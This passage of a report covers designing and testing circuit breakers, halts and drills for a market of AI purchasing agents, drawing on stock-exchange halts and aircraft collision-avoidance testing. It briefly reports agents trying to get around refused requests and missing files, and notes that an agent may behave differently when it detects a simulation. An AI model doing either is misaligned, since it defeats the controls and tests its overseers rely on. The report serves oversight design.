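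The protocol also leaves much about identity to its users. Each agent publishes an "agent card" with its name, skills and address, but the provider's name, security schemes and digital signature are optional, according to specification.website. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* adds that a signature protects the card but does not authenticate later requests. *A2A Protocol*, an anonymous guide, does not include rate limits in what it considers the specification's minimum.

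A market can make the optional fields compulsory for its members. Payment networks already identify agents in a similar way. Reid and colleagues describe Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. The open internet still lacks a trusted issuer of such identities. Withdrawing an identity there is also difficult, because nobody is in contact with everyone who might check it. Current systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

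In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three areas of work as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST invited comments on security threats and safeguards until 9 March and on a concept paper about identity and authorisation until 2 April. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes the resulting guidelines as voluntary, so they cannot compel anyone to honour a halt, though they may eventually give operators a common way to identify agents.

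The EU AI Act imposes duties mainly for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires organisations using the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until 2028.

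The high-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and safety components in the electricity supply. An agent that buys bolts would probably not count as high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 covers how the people responsible for one system control it. It does not require a provider to make its system stop when another company signals it to, or to match its limits to a competitor's.

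The company would therefore have to write its own halt rule for the wholesale market. AGNTCY notes that every A2A task has room for custom data, which the company could use for a halt notice giving the reason, the products affected and an expiry time. Agents that do not recognise the notice would ignore it, so the company should make support for it a condition of membership. Its own software should also refuse orders during a halt, whether or not the agents cooperate.

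## Testing safeguards that have never been used

The three-tier circuit breaker for the wholesale market is so far based on calculations. Nobody knows whether its software would stop 500 agents, whether a halt would end a panic, or how often it would obstruct honest buyers. Testing one of these may tell us nothing about the other two.

| Question | Tests that help to answer it | What they leave open |
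|--|--|--|
| Does the safeguard act when triggered? | Fault injection and joint drills | Whether acting helps |
| Does acting help? | Simulated crises, each run with and without the safeguard | How people and agents behave in a real crisis |
| Does it do harm on ordinary days? | Replaying records of normal trade, and shadow running, in which the safeguard records when it would have acted but does nothing | How agents change their behaviour once it is live |

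Even real use may not settle all three questions. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), the order that made the US stock market's circuit breakers permanent, found that the breakers had operated as designed in the four halts of March 2020 and did not appear to have harmed the market. But the SEC considered the evidence that they had calmed the market "not conclusive". A company whose breaker has never tripped will have to rely on simulation and judgement to assess whether it would have a calming effect.

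### The exchanges' drill of June 2019

The US stock market closes for the rest of the day if it falls 20 per cent. No fall had ever triggered this halt when, on Saturday 8 June 2019, the exchanges first jointly rehearsed how to open the morning after such a halt.

Preparing for the test was at least as useful as running it. The MWCB Working Group reports that the exchanges that list companies' shares turned out to have different plans for opening the day after a 20 per cent fall. A committee discussed a common procedure, and in March 2020 these exchanges changed their rules and systems so that each would open as on any other day. Exchanges with early trading hours would start then instead of waiting for the regular opening at 9:30. An industry-wide test on 12 September 2020 confirmed that the new arrangement worked.

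The preparation also exposed a fault in one of the systems that publish share prices. During a halt, the system rejected trade reports from the listing exchanges. Because it treated closing prices as trade reports, it would have rejected those exchanges' closing prices on any day when a 20 per cent fall closed the market. Its operators corrected this in March 2020 as well.

Both problems concerned what happens after trading stops, so testing only the halt would not have revealed them. The corrections came in the same month as the four real halts.

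The exchanges then dropped the next-day test for 2021 because the procedure was now the same as on any other day. Using the same procedure every day is worth copying, since staff need far less rehearsal for it than for one kept for emergencies. But it is a weaker reason to stop testing, because the morning after a 20 per cent fall would put unusual strain on many systems, and the closing-price fault was unrelated to opening times.

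### Regular tests and what firms must attest

The companies that distribute US share data run circuit-breaker tests four times a year. Under the rules that the SEC approved in 2022, the New York Stock Exchange must take part in every industry-wide test, and the trading firms it designates must join at least one a year. Each firm then attests that it is able to do the following, or has attempted to:

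- receive and process messages that halt trading
- receive and process messages that resume it
- receive and process market data related to the halt
- send orders after the halt in its usual way

A firm that could not process a message must report which one and, if it knows, why. The exchange keeps the records. Because attempting the test is enough to meet the requirement, a firm has less reason to hide a failure, and others can learn from it.

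However, the firms vouch for themselves, as Knight Capital's compliance department did. The tests also mainly cover messages, and years of testing did not prevent about 5,000 late options trades in March 2020. The company running the wholesale market should therefore check each operator's attestation against the market's own logs, which show whether that operator's agent stopped ordering.

### Simulating encounters between aircraft

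Engineers used simulation to test the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), because nobody would stage a real collision to test it. TCAS warns pilots of nearby aircraft and gives instructions to climb or descend if a collision seems imminent. If both aircraft carry it, the two units coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends.

The developers of TCAS did have accidents to study. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) traces interest in such a device to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. A 1978 collision near San Diego led to more work on it, and after a third in 1986 at Cerritos, California, Congress required it on large airliners. The three accidents killed 354 people, according to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012). They showed that a safeguard was needed,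 but three collisions were far too few to measure how well one worked.

Close encounters are much more common than collisions, so engineers built their tests from those:

1. They collected thousands of hours of radar data and picked out the occasions when two aircraft came close.
2. They turned these into statistics on speeds, angles and rates of climb.
3. A program drew random combinations from the statistics to create new, realistic encounters.
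4. It ran each encounter twice from the same starting point, with and without TCAS.
5. It counted near collisions, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The main result is the risk ratio, the chance of a near collision with TCAS divided by the chance without it. By 2007, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory could simulate a million encounters in about three and a half hours, using the same certified code that aircraft carry.

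In encounters typical of European airspace, TCAS removed about 98 per cent of the risk if both crews obeyed, a risk ratio of about 0.02. If one crew did not respond, the ratio was 0.23. If that happened in one encounter in ten, the overall ratio would be 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.23, or about 0.04, which is double the risk that remains when both crews always obey.

Test results also depend on which encounters are simulated. In *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) simulated 500,000 encounters from a US model, based on 393,077 real ones in more than 24 million flight hours. With one crew not responding, they found a ratio of about 0.10 for the version then in use, less than half the European figure, partly because more of the American aircraft were flying level, which makes their paths easier to predict. A safeguard for AI agents tested on one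 market's records may likewise perform quite differently in another.

### What simulation could not show about pilots

TCAS assumes that a pilot told to climb will start climbing within five seconds and reach 1,500 feet a minute. Kuchar and Drumm checked this against radar records from the Boston area for June 2005 to January 2006. Only 13 per cent of responses met the assumption. In 63 per cent the pilot responded in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 24 per cent the aircraft moved the opposite way. Some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and decided they did not need to climb.

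A simulation can include pilots who disobey instructions from TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, but only real flights show how common they are. Monitoring in Europe also found that an unexpectedly high number of pilots responded to the instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" by climbing or descending faster when they should have slowed. The designers replaced the phrase with "level off, level off".

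The worst failure occurred over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002. An air traffic controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend just before their TCAS instructed them to climb, and they followed the controller. The crew of a DHL cargo jet obeyed their TCAS and descended too. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. TCAS could have reversed its instructions, but the Russian aircraft's unit had to start the reversal, and it calculated as though its crew were climbing.

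Espindle and colleagues write that European modelling revealed this problem with reversals in early 2000, more than two years before the accident. They were still assessing the correction in 2009. Kuchar and Drumm report simulations of the correction in encounters where one crew disobeyed. In the encounters it affected, the correction prevented a near collision in 22 per cent and caused one in 2 per cent. Anyone testing a safeguard should report both figures, since an average improvement can hide new accidents.

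Pilots remained the largest source of uncertainty. In *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*, Stroeve (2023) varied pilots' responses and sensor errors at random and found that conventional estimates often understate the risk of a near collision. Whether crews responded at all affected that risk far more than whether the aircraft used TCAS or its successor, ACAS X.

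### How engineers tuned ACAS X

The rules inside TCAS grew more complicated as engineers patched one problem after another. For ACAS X, they instead gave a computer a statistical model of how aircraft move, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for each alert. The computer worked backwards from a possible collision to find the action with the lowest expected penalty in every situation, and stored the results in a table.

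The team then tested the table on four kinds of encounter:

- more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert, replayed with the new system
- random encounters from a statistical model of US airspace
- specific procedures, such as landings on parallel runways, sometimes with deliberate mistakes by pilots or controllers
- rare and extremely difficult encounters

The replays helped to show how ACAS X would behave on ordinary days. In some situations, more than 80 per cent of TCAS alerts came during normal, safe flying, and pilots who receive needless alerts can learn to ignore the device. After six rounds of testing and adjustment, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that ACAS X reduced the risk of collision by 47 per cent compared with TCAS and issued 40 per cent fewer alerts. But it issued 38 per cent more alerts during approaches to parallel runways, because the model used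 to produce its table did not include these approaches.

The wholesale market could use the same method without a record of crises. Its staff would collect bursts of orders from the logs, measure their size, speed and the number of agents involved, and use those statistics to generate thousands of new bursts. They would run each one with and without the circuit breaker, compare the unwanted spending, and count the runs in which the breaker made things worse.

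One advantage of markets over aviation is that a simulation can include the agents' real software if operators supply it. But the people who are responsible for the agents cannot be copied, and an agent may act differently if it can tell that no real factory needs the bolts. Most aircraft simulations involve only two aircraft, which is too few for a panic. To check whether the new TCAS phrase would push an aircraft towards a third one, Espindle and colleagues had to recreate real traffic near Boston. They found no extra alerts but could reproduce only about a quarter of the recorded cases.

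### Fault injection and live drills for agents

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see how a system responds. The faults injected by Paul and Nandy, whose circuit breakers kept most faults from spreading between components, included gradually slowing down a tool, corrupting numbers as they passed between programs and secretly replacing the model behind a search tool. They measured how far each fault spread, how long it took to detect, what proportion of requests it affected and how long recovery took. Giving each component its own share of memory and connections cut the proportion of requests affected from 78 to 28 per cent.

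Systems with at least three safeguards recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only basic monitoring. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that this comparison overstates the safeguards' benefit because many companies already use simple measures such as waiting longer between retries.

One operator can run such tests alone, but it takes a drill with several operators connected to find the failures between organisations that Reid and colleagues describe. Three drills cover most of what participants in the wholesale market need to learn.

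In the first test, staff block one seller's messages to its buyers but let the buyers' messages through, since a one-way failure is harder to recognise than a complete one. They check that both sides switch to fixed offers and that no buyer pays twice. They also look for agents that try to get around the fault, as many did in the experiments with missing files and refused requests.

The second test is to flood the escalation desk with realistic cases, a few of them fraudulent. Reviewers fail if they approve everything, no matter how quickly they clear the queue.

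In the third test, staff trip the circuit breaker with real operators connected. Like the exchanges, they can do this while the market is closed, using test products and test money but the agents' normal software. Beforehand, each operator writes down what its agent will do during the halt and in the first minute after it. Comparing 500 answers takes little work and may reveal conflicts before the drill.

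A live drill can cause harm if a test order reaches a real supplier. Staff should therefore start with ten agents, then 50, then all 500, and one person should have the power to end the drill immediately. The first drill can be announced, because preparing for it is part of the benefit. Later drills should be a surprise so that staff can measure how fast people notice the problem.

### A drill plan with pass marks

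The market company should set the pass marks before each drill, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. Most of the marks below come from the earlier calculations, so a failure shows which part of the design uses a wrong number.

| Drill | What the staff do | Pass mark |
|--|--|--|
| Silence a partner | Block one seller's messages to 50 buyers | The seller and all 50 buyers use fixed offers within two minutes, and nobody pays twice |
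| Remove price information | Switch off the price service for 40 minutes | Orders fall in stages to about 700, 400 and 100 a minute, and at least 99 per cent of urgent orders go through |
| Flood the desk | Send 1,000 cases in ten minutes, 100 of them urgent | An alarm sounds within 30 seconds, every case gets an answer or its default within five minutes, and people settle at least 70 urgent cases and approve no fraud |
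| Trip the breaker | Make every agent double its orders | Within 90 seconds only urgent orders go through, and after the halt the backlog clears within 40 minutes without a second trip |
| Stop every agent | Raise a surprise alarm at night | All 500 agents have stopped within 15 minutes |

Suppose the last drill takes 20 minutes instead of 15. With a limit of 4 orders a minute per agent, the exposure rises from $6 million to $8 million. The company then has to speed up its response, lower the limit or accept the larger exposure.

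Passing a test once is weak evidence that a safeguard is reliable. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a stop command works at least 99 per cent of the time, the company would need 299 independent successes in a row. Agents with the same software tend to succeed or fail together, so stopping 500 of them once does not count as 500 independent tests. The company can run hundreds of trials in simulation and use live drills to check the real connections and the people involved.

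Shadow running shows how the breaker behaves on ordinary days. By the earlier estimate, the breaker's first tier should trip by accident about once a year. If that is right, the chance of two or more trips in three months is under 3 per cent, so seeing two would be a good reason to recalculate the estimate. But shadow running cannot reveal a magnet effect, because the breaker doesn't stop anything and agents therefore have no reason to rush to act before it trips.

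### When a safeguard goes stale

A safeguard can pass every test and become dangerous later without anyone changing it. Germany's 50.2 Hz rule was harmless until solar power grew, and Waymo kept a confirmation rule from when it had few cars. Kochenderfer and colleagues expected TCAS to alert too often to be useful once better navigation let aircraft fly closer together.

The speed of response also matters. Kuchar and Drumm describe simulations of TCAS on Global Hawk, a military drone piloted from the ground. The risk rose sharply once responses took longer than 10 to 15 seconds, and with long enough delays TCAS could cause more collisions than it prevented.

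A safeguard's trigger levels can become outdated between scheduled reviews. By July 1996, rising share prices had reduced the falls needed to trigger the first US circuit breakers from 12 and 19 per cent to 4.5 and 7 per cent. In January 1997 the SEC approved higher levels and said it would work on procedures for re-evaluating them at least once a year. Less than nine months later, the new levels triggered a trading halt that many thought unnecessary. If the number of agents in a market doubles every six months, there will be four times as many at each annual review as at the one before.

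The 2022 rules tie reviews to events instead. The exchanges must report to the SEC within six months of any halt. They must also review the breakers after a market fall of more than 5 per cent, which is short of the first halt level, and whenever an exchange changes how it reopens after a halt. The wholesale market can add triggers for growth:

| Review when | Reason |
|--|--|
| Average orders rise by 2 per cent | No trigger level then keeps both false trips and losses within their limits |
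| The number of agents rises by 10 per cent | The exposure rises by 10 per cent too |
| Agents react to a price change in half the time | People have less time to notice a panic |
| One model runs 50 more agents than at the last review | More agents may fail, or take the same default, together |
| Operators with 10 per cent of orders change models within a month | Earlier simulations used the old models |
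| Normal escalations rise from 2 to 3 a minute | The desk can settle only five |
| Orders reach 1,200 in a minute, or any safeguard acts | A near miss or a real trip provides new evidence |
| A connected platform changes its halt rules | The two sets of rules may no longer fit together |

The first figure follows from the earlier calculation, which showed that the trigger had to be between about 1,231 and 1,250 orders a minute. Growth of 2 per cent eliminates that range. A program should check all these numbers every day and notify a named person, since people are likely to forget to count agents while everything is going well.

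### A checklist for accepting or rejecting a design

The reviewer should be someone who neither designed the safeguard nor profits from the trade it might interrupt. A design that fails any row of the table should go back to its designers, unless the only gap is evidence that acting helps. In that case, the reviewer can accept the safeguard provisionally, as long as a false trip does little damage and staff can switch it off. The breaker's first tier, which only delays unusual orders by ten minutes, could qualify. The third tier, which stops nearly all trade, should first pass a simulation and a joint drill.

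| The reviewer asks | Reject the design if |
|--|--|
| What loss does it limit? | It guards against one imagined cause and sets no limit on the loss |
| Is it worth its cost? | Nobody has worked out the break-even chance of a crisis |
| Where do the trigger levels come from? | The designer cannot estimate both false trips and the loss just below the trigger |
| Can it really stop an action? | It relies on a language model's cooperation, or another program can send orders past it |
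| What if every agent responds at once? | Nobody has added up the combined effect |
| What if some agents or people do not comply? | It works only if everyone obeys |
| What if the safeguard itself fails? | Its failure either stops all trade or removes every limit |
| What happens while nobody answers? | Agents wait without a time limit or a tested default |
| Can anyone profit by setting it off? | A partner can gain better terms or extra permissions |
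| How does trade resume? | The backlog could trip it again, or operators have different plans |
| Does it act, does acting help, and does it do harm on ordinary days? | One test result serves as the answer to all three |
| When will someone review it? | The plan names a date but no change in scale, speed or models |
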